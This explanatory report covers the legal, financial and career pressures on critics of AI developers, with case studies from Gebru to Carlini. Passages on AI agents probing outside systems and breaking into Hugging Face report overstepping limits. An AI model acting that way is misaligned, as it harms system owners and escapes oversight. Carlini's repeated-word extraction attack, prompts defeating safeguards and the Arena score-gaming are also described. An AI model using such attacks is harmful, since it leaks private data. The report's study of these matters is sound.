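In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied its work.

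OpenAI used the accusation to attack The New York Times's evidence and did not sue for breach of contract. The Times was not a typical critic, since it was also demanding a great deal of money from OpenAI. Still, an independent researcher who tests whether a model has memorised copyrighted work uses much the same methods. In a later filing, the newspaper complained of a "troubling admission" by OpenAI that it was already tracking users' efforts to investigate its use of copyrighted material.

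The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that developers could enforce many of these terms. They argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that no developer had tried to enforce its terms beyond suspending accounts, such as by seeking damages or a court order. A software company can normally rely on copyright, because a customer who breaks the conditions of a licence loses permission to copy the program. But US copyright protects only what humans create, so it probably doesn't cover most of what a model writes, or the numbers that training produces inside the model. Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law. A contract usually binds only people who agreed to it, and federal copyright law may override state contract claims that try to create similar rights.

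Their argument is strongest for people who download a model or receive its output from someone else. It is weaker for a researcher with a customer account, who agreed to the terms. But even a researcher who breaks a valid contract may owe very little, because the developer has to show what it lost from the breach.

Proof of loss was important in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The nonprofit had published research on hate speech on X, Musk's social network. X sued in 2023, claiming that the researchers had breached its terms by the way they collected data and that their reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that the advertisers had left because of what the centre published, not how it collected the data, and wrote that X was "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

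The same reasoning would help someone testing an AI model. Suppose a researcher sends 5,000 forbidden prompts, using $50 of the developer's computing, and then publishes results that cost the developer a $5 million customer. On Breyer's reasoning, the developer could claim at most the $50 for breach of contract. To recover the $5 million, it would have to sue for defamation and show that the results were false.

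### Computer misuse and technical locks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The defendant was a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. The ruling suggests that researchers who ask a chatbot forbidden questions through their own accounts are not hacking, although no court seems to have settled whether this applies to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

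A researcher takes a bigger risk by returning after the company has revoked their access. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An AI developer could make a similar argument about someone who opens a new account after a suspension. The developer would still have to prove its losses, and X's claim under the act also failed because X hadn't shown any technological harm.

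The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing locks that protect copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. An AI model's refusal to answer seems different, because it restricts what the model writes and does not usually protect a particular copyrighted work. Filters that stop a model from reproducing books or revealing its own code are closer to a lock. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for AI safety research, partly because it thought researchers' problems came more from companies' control of accounts than from this law. Researchers who break into protected software therefore face some legal uncertainty, but the law is unlikely to be much use against those who only type questions.

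### Trade secrets and defamation

Trade secret law is mainly a danger to people who publish leaked material. US law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, but a contract can forbid it. Reporters who lawfully receive leaked information about a matter of public concern have strong constitutional protection, but the employee who gave it to them usually has much less.

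Developers have used this claim against each other. In June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Earlier in the case, OpenAI had complained that xAI was trying to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Encode had made a similar complaint about OpenAI six months before.

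To win a defamation case in the United States, a famous company normally has to show that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calling a company reckless is probably an opinion, but saying that its model failed 40% of its safety tests is a statement of fact, and a critic who made up the figure would risk liability. Critics who made an honest mistake would usually win in the United States but would be less protected in England, where defendants have to prove that what they said was true.

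Defamation suits are also risky for a developer, because critics who argue that their claims were true can use discovery to demand internal documents about the model's safety. A company that sued over a claim that its testing was poor might have to give the critic its test results.

### SLAPPs and the price of winning

These claims have weaknesses, but defending against even a weak claim costs money. A company that brings a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) can therefore hurt a critic without winning the case.

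In a hypothetical case, a developer sues a researcher for $1 million, the researcher has a 95% chance of winning, and the defence costs $150,000. The researcher's expected loss is $200,000, made up of $50,000 in expected damages and the $150,000 defence, which the researcher has to pay for even after winning. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could spend the same $150,000 on its own lawyers with little effect on its finances.

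Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws to reduce this imbalance. In California, defendants can ask for an early ruling, but must show that the lawsuit arises from their speech on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge throws out the claim and the plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this law successfully against X's state-law claims.

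The US has no general federal anti-SLAPP law, state laws differ in strength, and some federal courts won't apply them. The state laws also don't cover claims under federal law, such as those for computer misuse. A critic may still have to find a lawyer and pay the legal fees upfront, recovering them later if at all.

An anti-SLAPP motion can also fail. Ian Linkletter, a technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, criticised Proctorio, whose software monitors students during online exams. In 2020 he posted links to the company's unlisted training videos for instructors, and Proctorio sued him for copyright infringement and breach of confidence. Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law. A judge let the main claims continue in 2022, and an appeal court agreed in 2023, more than two and a half years after the lawsuit began. Proctorio's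 complaint was more specific than an objection to criticism, since Linkletter had shared its material. He could have expressed his opinions without the links, but he would have lost much of his evidence.

Anti-SLAPP laws would generally have done little for the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, because OpenAI hadn't sued them, so there was no claim to dismiss. The nonprofits could object or ask a judge to quash the subpoenas, but they had no general right to recover their legal fees from OpenAI if they succeeded. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees.

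## Hiring, collaboration and funding after criticism

Critics who keep their jobs and accounts and avoid lawsuits can still be turned down for later jobs or grants because of what they said. The risk depends partly on how many of the field's jobs, models and computers belong to companies.

### How much of the field depends on companies

In 2024, 442 people with new AI doctorates from the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, academia or government, and 288 of them (65%) chose industry, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share was 77% in 2022. Companies hired about as many people in both years, but the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. "Industry" includes every kind of company, so some of these people probably work for firms that don't mind public criticism of OpenAI.

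Pay also draws established researchers into industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment data. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the sample included 42,000 AI researchers, of whom 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Those who moved from a university to a company earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and published 65% fewer papers a year. A company can therefore make researchers less public just by hiring them, even if it doesn't object to their opinions.

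Companies dominate model building even more than hiring. Stanford HAI reports that they produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 on their own, while universities produced one. The list is hand-picked and doesn't cover every model, but anyone who wants to help build a leading model has few employers to choose from outside industry.

Computing power is concentrated too, but an academic who has criticised Anthropic can still rent chips from a cloud company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent the rest of what they use. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a little over a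 third of the world total of 17.1 million estimated by Stanford HAI.

Safety researchers may depend on the developers more than these averages suggest, but the data are weak. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. In most cohorts, at least half the respondents said they worked for an AI safety organisation, either a nonprofit or a company. The published results also have a "frontier lab" column, but they don't define the term and they count some people under several kinds of employer, so they don't show how many alumni joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alumni with good jobs were also probably more likely to reply.

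### Penalties without a blacklist

No blacklist of AI critics shared by companies seems to have come to light. Critics could still be shut out of jobs without one if enough people separately decided that hiring them was more trouble than it was worth.

Publicly criticising a developer could hurt someone's job prospects through references. In the MATS survey, 21 people credited a mentor's reference with helping their careers, and some MATS mentors work for the large developers. A mentor who tells a colleague that a candidate is "brilliant but difficult" may be giving an honest opinion or punishing the candidate for a critical blog post, and the candidate won't hear the conversation. MATS has mentors' evaluations of its fellows, so it could check whether fellows who had publicly criticised a developer got fewer interviews there than equally rated fellows who had not. It would need to count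 applications as well as interviews, because critics may not want to work for a company they have criticised.

Co-authors have their own access to protect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how academics who rely on a social media platform's data feed may be reluctant to publish work that uses data collected without permission, because the platform could cut them off. For one large project, Meta picked two lead academics who already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta programme. An independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Critics who had stayed out of the earlier programme were ineligible, so Meta didn't have to reject them.

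Publication records could show whether AI critics lose collaborators. If critics stopped publishing with co-authors at AI companies but kept their university co-authors, fear of losing access would be a plausible explanation. If they lost both groups, they might have changed subject or become hard to work with. Finding out who ended a collaboration and why would require asking the people involved or reading their emails.

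Conferences depend on sponsors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how Imperial Tobacco regularly helped fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but withheld the money after the faculty's students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Large technology companies have sponsored NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, at the highest level every year since 2015. Google also sponsored the first three meetings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

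No AI developer is known to have withdrawn sponsorship over a critical speaker. Conferences publish their sponsors' names, so researchers could check whether more sponsors than usual leave after a controversial programme. They would find it much harder to tell whether nervous organisers had avoided inviting a critic, unless someone had kept early drafts of the programme.

Grants and free computing credits usually run out unless the funder renews them, and the funder seldom has to explain a refusal. Suppose a company normally renews 60% of its grants, but only eight of the 20 held by critics. This would look suspicious if reviewers had scored the critics' work as highly as everyone else's, but a researcher would still want more cases, or a message linking the refusals to the criticism, because chance alone would produce a result that low about once in 18 tries.

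In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked the CVs of academics who had edited papers on social media. They found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which technology companies had funded these academics. If most grants don't appear in public records, outsiders won't notice when a company declines to renew one.

Academics have reason to worry about hiring, collaboration and funding all at once. Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 university researchers for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. Many universities and public funders reward partnerships with companies. Interviewees with insecure jobs expected to move between academia and industry, and saw good relations with industry as critical to their careers.

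### What studies of industry money have found

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, which Abdalla and Abdalla presented at a conference in 2021, is the best-known attempt to measure academics' financial ties to technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found enough information about 149 of them to tell whether a large technology company had ever funded their research. Of those 149, 77 (52%) had received such funding. When student fellowships and past jobs were also counted, the share with a financial tie rose to 84%. Of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics, 32 had a tie.

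These percentages leave out more than 100 professors whose funding was unknown. If none of the professors with unknown research funding had received company money, the 52% would fall to 29%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73%. The four universities are unusually prestigious, and the figures predate Anthropic. The authors wrote that they couldn't prove any company meant to influence academics, but they thought the money would distort research whatever the companies intended.

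Later work has covered far more papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences for company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at the employers of researchers who published on language processing. The results vary widely, mainly because each team counted something different.

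| Study | Sample | What counted as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2018–22 | Company money acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-processing papers, 2000–24 | At least one author with a company affiliation | 28% |
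| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | 295 social media papers in leading journals | An author's recent funding from, job at or joint work with a platform company | 49% |

The 10% is a minimum, since some authors don't acknowledge their funders. Bosten and Kleinberg's figure rose to more than a third in 2024. They also noted that the main conferences in their field don't require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

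Where journals do require disclosure, authors often don't comply. Of the social media papers, 49% had a company tie, but readers could have identified one in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly criticises an AI policy article by Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

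Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Companies may pick the best researchers or give them better computers, so the difference isn't evidence of favouritism. But citations help people get jobs, so academics who do without company money may fall behind even if nobody holds their opinions against them. The companies' reputation can also put outside researchers at a disadvantage. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained of a widespread assumption that the AI companies "have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about".

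Two of the studies also looked at what researchers chose to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame its users, but they couldn't show that funding caused it. They found no such imbalance in research on mental health or political behaviour.

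*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly studied models before release and studied bias less. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk problems in products already in use, such as persuasion or bad medical advice. Since the university figure is also low, commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because they can't get the data.

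### Taking money and changing one's mind

These studies show that ties to companies are common, but none of them documents a researcher softening a criticism to keep a grant. Funded researchers could be less critical than others even if none of them has changed what they wrote to please a company.

If a company funds only researchers who don't think its model is dangerous, the researchers it funds will be less critical than others, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" in their 2025 paper. For example, if 40 of 100 researchers think the model is dangerous and the company funds 20 of the other 60, none of the funded researchers will criticise it, compared with half of the remaining 80. The funded researchers can then publish more, win promotion and train students, so the whole field may gradually become less critical.

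A study would have to follow the same people over time to separate selection from pressure. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same method would work for grants. If funded researchers became gentler about their funder but stayed just as hard on its competitors, that would be strong evidence of pressure. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

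Medicine and nutrition have better evidence because a trial usually has a clear result that either favours the sponsor or doesn't. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. A similar effect is plausible in AI, but its size could be very different.

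Company funding may also change which questions researchers ask. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit the company, even without being told to. A researcher who did this could report every result honestly, but the public would still lose the studies he or she decided not to propose.

### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, published "Decoding Intentions", a paper written with colleagues about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. "Decoding Intentions" criticised the frenzy that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to it.

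Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and said the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times report summarised by Futurism. He then tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which also relied on the Times. A source told The New Yorker that he had played directors off against each other to do it, as reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Toner later said that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

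The board dismissed Altman that November, but he was back within five days, and Toner and other directors resigned as part of his return, according to The Decoder. Because she had helped to dismiss the chief executive, she would probably have had to leave after his return whatever she had published. Altman's earlier attempt to remove her, if the accounts are right, is much better evidence of retaliation.

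Altman had some reason to be annoyed, since most companies would be unhappy if a director publicly praised a competitor, especially while a regulator was asking questions. But OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director could reasonably think comparing companies' safety practices served that mission. Altman could also have asked her for warning of future papers without trying to replace her.

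Few academics sit on the board of a company they study, so Toner's case is weak evidence about ordinary hiring. Her main job was at Georgetown, which OpenAI didn't control.

### Donors who own shares in a developer

A safety nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies can still have an indirect tie to one through a donor who owns shares in that company. Suppose a donor has $500 million of Anthropic shares and gives a nonprofit $5 million a year. If the nonprofit published a report that reduced the value of the shares by 2%, the donor would lose $10 million, twice the annual grant. The staff can work this out, and might hesitate to publish such a report even if the donor has never mentioned the subject.

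The donor might not mind, since someone who gives money to AI safety presumably worries about AI and may want to know if Anthropic is careless. A donor who planned to give the shares away would have less personal wealth at stake, but the nonprofit's future income would then depend on Anthropic's share price.

Donors' shares could also lead nonprofits to criticise competitors more. A nonprofit with this donor could attack OpenAI without hurting its main source of income, and might even help it. To check for this bias, a researcher could compare how often nonprofits criticise each developer with what their donors own. A change in criticism after a donor bought or sold shares would be stronger evidence, since it would rule out that the donor had chosen a nonprofit with similar opinions. Nonprofits could make this easier by publishing their large donors' holdings.

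### Where critics can still find work and money

AI developers compete for talented people, which limits what any one of them can do to a critic. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2019 (in 2015 dollars), compared with $392,000 for their academic counterparts. A company paying that much has good reason to overlook an applicant's complaints about a competitor. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. A good public record therefore seems to help people get hired, though the study didn't separate papers that criticised companies from the rest.

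This protects sought-after candidates more than beginners, because a company with hundreds of qualified applicants for a junior post can reject one it has concerns about and still hire someone good.

Critics can also seek money from public bodies and nonprofits, which funded 51% of the AI conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, five times the share with company funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues, who accused AI companies of severely neglecting the risks of their products. A critic who depends on such funders may feel pressure to keep finding fault.

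A company may fund criticism of its competitor. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the software company Oracle funded the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that investigated Google's influence on academics. Google responded by pointing out Oracle's funding.

Rival developers are less likely to support someone whose criticism applies to all of them. OpenAI or Anthropic might welcome a report that the other's tests are poor, but neither has a commercial reason to fund a researcher who concludes that both should delay their next model.

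## What prominent critics have gained

Some people have gained influence after a dispute with an AI developer, and a few have gained a better job. Broadcasters, foundations, universities and competing companies have rewarded critics, usually for different kinds of criticism.

### Coxon's resignation and its reception

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Before his resignation posts in September 2026, he was "a little-known engineer" (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Five days after the posts, he was on ABC's Sunday politics programme (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). He appeared on PBS NewsHour on 17 September, and a headline that day called him the face of AI safety (Hindustan Times, *The Anonymous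 Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, 2026).

Politicians responded just as fast. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who rarely sides with Sanders, called the risk "scary as hell". Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify, and on 5 October he told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The hearing was the first for all 51 members since 2022, according to Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026).

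His effect on policy is harder to judge. Four days after his posts, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed the same day. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists a series of incidents that month in which AI agents had got into or probed outside systems, so the executives had other reasons to speak. The executives' statements then drew further attention to the subject (*AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so they account for some of the later publicity.

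In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. By early December, Congress was considering three serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Coxon may have helped, but nobody can say whether those bills would exist without him.

The publicity had not obviously brought Coxon a new job by October, when coverage of his testimony still described him by his old ones.

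### Why other warnings got less notice

Criticising a famous company brings a critic attention because people who have never heard of the researcher have heard of the company. This is only part of the explanation, since Mrinank Sharma and Coxon both left Anthropic in 2026 but drew very different audiences. Sharma left the safeguards team in February, warning that "the world is in peril". His announcement got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's got more than 115 million in about a day. (X counts a view whenever it displays a post, so one person can account for several.) Sharma was less interested in an audience, since he wrote that he might study poetry and wanted to become invisible for a while, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

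Lichtenberg attributes much of it to timing. American opinion was only just turning against data centres when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in one survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) noted gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong.

Coxon's colleagues also helped, because readers had no way to judge an unknown 27-year-old but could see that more senior people at the same company agreed with him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorsed his post and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

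Luck may also have mattered a good deal. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A small early advantage, such as one widely followed account sharing a post, can grow into a very large one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is poor evidence that he was more right than Sharma. Someone planning to resign therefore can't count on the same reception.

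Alex Turner's criticism was more specific than either of theirs and got less notice. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that he said had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the material to two policy executives. Turner told the New York council that they "never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited". Turner left in June 2026. Three months later, Lichtenberg's list of notable safety resignations since 2023 did not include him. The council then subpoenaed him to testify alongside Coxon, which gave him a larger platform, though most of the headlines were about Coxon.

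### What a costly resignation signals

Critics who give up money to speak are hard to accuse of having a financial motive. Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case, because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he thought refusing might cost him most of his family's wealth. He eventually kept the equity, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

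His 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI, "What 2026 Looks Like", held up well and had already earned him a following among people who make such predictions. His refusal introduced him to a wider public, and Time magazine put him on its 2024 list of influential people in AI. That recognition can't have come from *AI 2027*, the scenario that made him much better known, because he published it later.

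Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, which released *AI 2027* in April 2025. The website had about a million visitors. In September 2025 the nonprofit reported a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The money pays for a team, so it doesn't replace Kokotajlo's old salary, but it lets him do the work he left OpenAI to do. On 30 September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly "so I could speak more freely about the industry" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

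Much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. This connection did not obviously make Kokotajlo gentler towards Anthropic in his testimony, where he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and asked the government to intervene.

Coxon gave weaker evidence of his sincerity. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since he had left before any of his equity there vested. But he still owned equity in OpenAI. Some sceptics think dire warnings about AI advertise the product by making it sound all-powerful. If so, Coxon still had something to gain, though that theory is strained, since he was also asking governments to regulate OpenAI. In any case, a sacrifice can only show that a critic believes what he says, and Coxon could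 be sincere but wrong about extinction.

Jan Leike, by contrast, seems to have given up fairly little. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Less than two weeks later he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead similar research. His seniority gave people a reason to listen to him even though he had made no great financial sacrifice.

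Anthropic probably hired Leike for his reputation as a researcher rather than for his criticism of OpenAI. He was already one of the best-known people in his field, and any company that wanted to do alignment research would have been glad to have him. But his case shows that publicly criticising one leading developer need not put off another, at least when the second advertises itself as the safer one.

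### Gebru and the paper Google wanted withdrawn

Timnit Gebru was also well known before her dispute. "Gender Shades", which she published with Joy Buolamwini in 2018, found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. By 2020 she was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She then wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper discussed the environmental harm and biases of large language models, which Google was building and using in its search engine.

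Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. She replied with conditions for staying, and in December 2020 Google ended her employment. The company said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

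If Google hoped to limit the paper's influence, it failed. The dispute made the paper international news before it was published, and other researchers have since cited it thousands of times. Some of this attention would have come anyway, because ChatGPT made the subject much more important two years later. Still, few papers about language models had a general readership in 2020. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits later brought similar publicity to some of its critics.

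A year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and other donors. She had lost a senior job and access to Google's resources, but gained an organisation in which no company could tell her to withdraw a paper. Her many friends in the field and her existing reputation among foundations helped. A junior researcher whose manager quietly blocked a similar paper would have struggled to get press coverage, and even more to get foundation funding.

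### Critics who had less to lose

Miles Brundage left OpenAI on better terms. He had been its senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence, and when he resigned he complained about publishing restrictions but praised his colleagues. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, with about $7.5 million in funding. Its donors included people who worked at AI companies. He also led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*. His expertise probably mattered more to the donors than his criticism of OpenAI, since an audit institute needs someone who knows how these companies work.

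Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built their reputations in academia. Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, became known in 2008 for showing that he could identify people in film ratings that Netflix had released as anonymous. In 2019 he gave a lecture, "How to recognize AI snake oil", and the slides spread widely online. He and Kapoor, then his doctoral student, started a newsletter on the subject. In 2023 Time put both men on its first list of influential people in AI, and in 2024 they published a book on the same subject as the newsletter.

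They often criticised particular claims by developers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and advertised its exam results, they pointed to a test by the programmer Horace He. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy coding problems published before its training data ended, but none of ten equally easy problems published afterwards. This suggested that the model had memorised the older answers, which made the exam results a doubtful guide to its ability.

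Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have suffered little for their criticism. OpenAI didn't employ them, and Narayanan had a permanent job. Kapoor was more exposed because he was a student who would soon need a job, but he was publishing with Narayanan, a well-known professor who would share any blame.

### Refutations that others can reproduce

Nicholas Carlini has made a career of showing that other people's security measures don't work. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he began with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. In 2018 he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined nine defences against such images from papers that a leading conference had just accepted.

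An attacker usually fools an image classifier by calculating, for each pixel, whether lightening or darkening it will push the system towards a mistake. Seven of the nine defences relied on making this calculation fail. The classifier still had weak spots, and the three researchers could find them by approximating the step that had failed. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their paper won an award at another leading conference, and Google hired Carlini the same year.

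While at Google in 2023, Carlini also attacked a competitor's product, ChatGPT. He and his colleagues found that asking it to repeat one word forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Carlini moved to Anthropic in 2025.

Two leading developers have paid Carlini to find faults, whereas Coxon and Kokotajlo had to leave such companies to say what they wanted. One reason is that anyone with the right skills can rerun Carlini's attacks, so an employer doesn't have to trust his motives. A successful attack also proves his ability, which a resignation letter can't do. Another reason is that companies can use what he finds. OpenAI could block the repeated-word trick, but a developer can't fix the objection that it shouldn't be building a model by patching the model.

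A reproducible result doesn't settle every question. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. But the version on the website had been specially tuned for conversation. When Chatbot Arena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

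Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and Kapoor was another co-author. Critics of the study could point to Cohere's commercial interest, but this didn't affect the arithmetic. The paper won the authors a lot of attention from other researchers. The Arena's operators disputed parts of it and defended private testing, and they still raised $100 million from investors three weeks later.

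### Who rewards critics, and for what

| Critic | Standing beforehand | Main reward | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Unknown to the public | Publicity, invitations to testify | Broadcasters, politicians |
| Kokotajlo | Known for his forecasts | A funded nonprofit | A philanthropic fund and private donors |
| Gebru | A leading researcher on bias in AI | A funded institute | Foundations |
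| Leike | Joint head of OpenAI's main safety team | A senior research job | Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor |
| Brundage | Senior adviser at OpenAI | A funded nonprofit | Donors, including some staff of AI companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A professor and his student | Readers, a successful book | The press and the public |
| Carlini | A doctoral student | Research jobs | Google, then Anthropic |

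Among these successful critics, prior standing seems to have helped a great deal with funding. Before starting their organisations, Gebru, Kokotajlo and Brundage all had records that a donor could examine. Coxon had no such record and still reached a much larger audience than any of them, but a foundation deciding whether to fund five years of research would want to know more than the size of his readership.

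Savings matter because the rewards come late, if at all. Gebru's institute opened a year after she left Google. By then, someone with a family and no savings might have had to take another job in the industry, perhaps at a company that preferred its staff to stay quiet. Coxon had three years of industry pay as well as his equity in OpenAI.

Insiders also have the advantage of recent first-hand knowledge, which fades after they leave. Reporters had good reason to quote Coxon on how people at Anthropic talked about extinction because he had been there the week before. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and has not seen its newest models from the inside. He now relies more on his forecasting and on what current staff publish, and he quoted an OpenAI researcher twice in his five-minute statement to the Senate.

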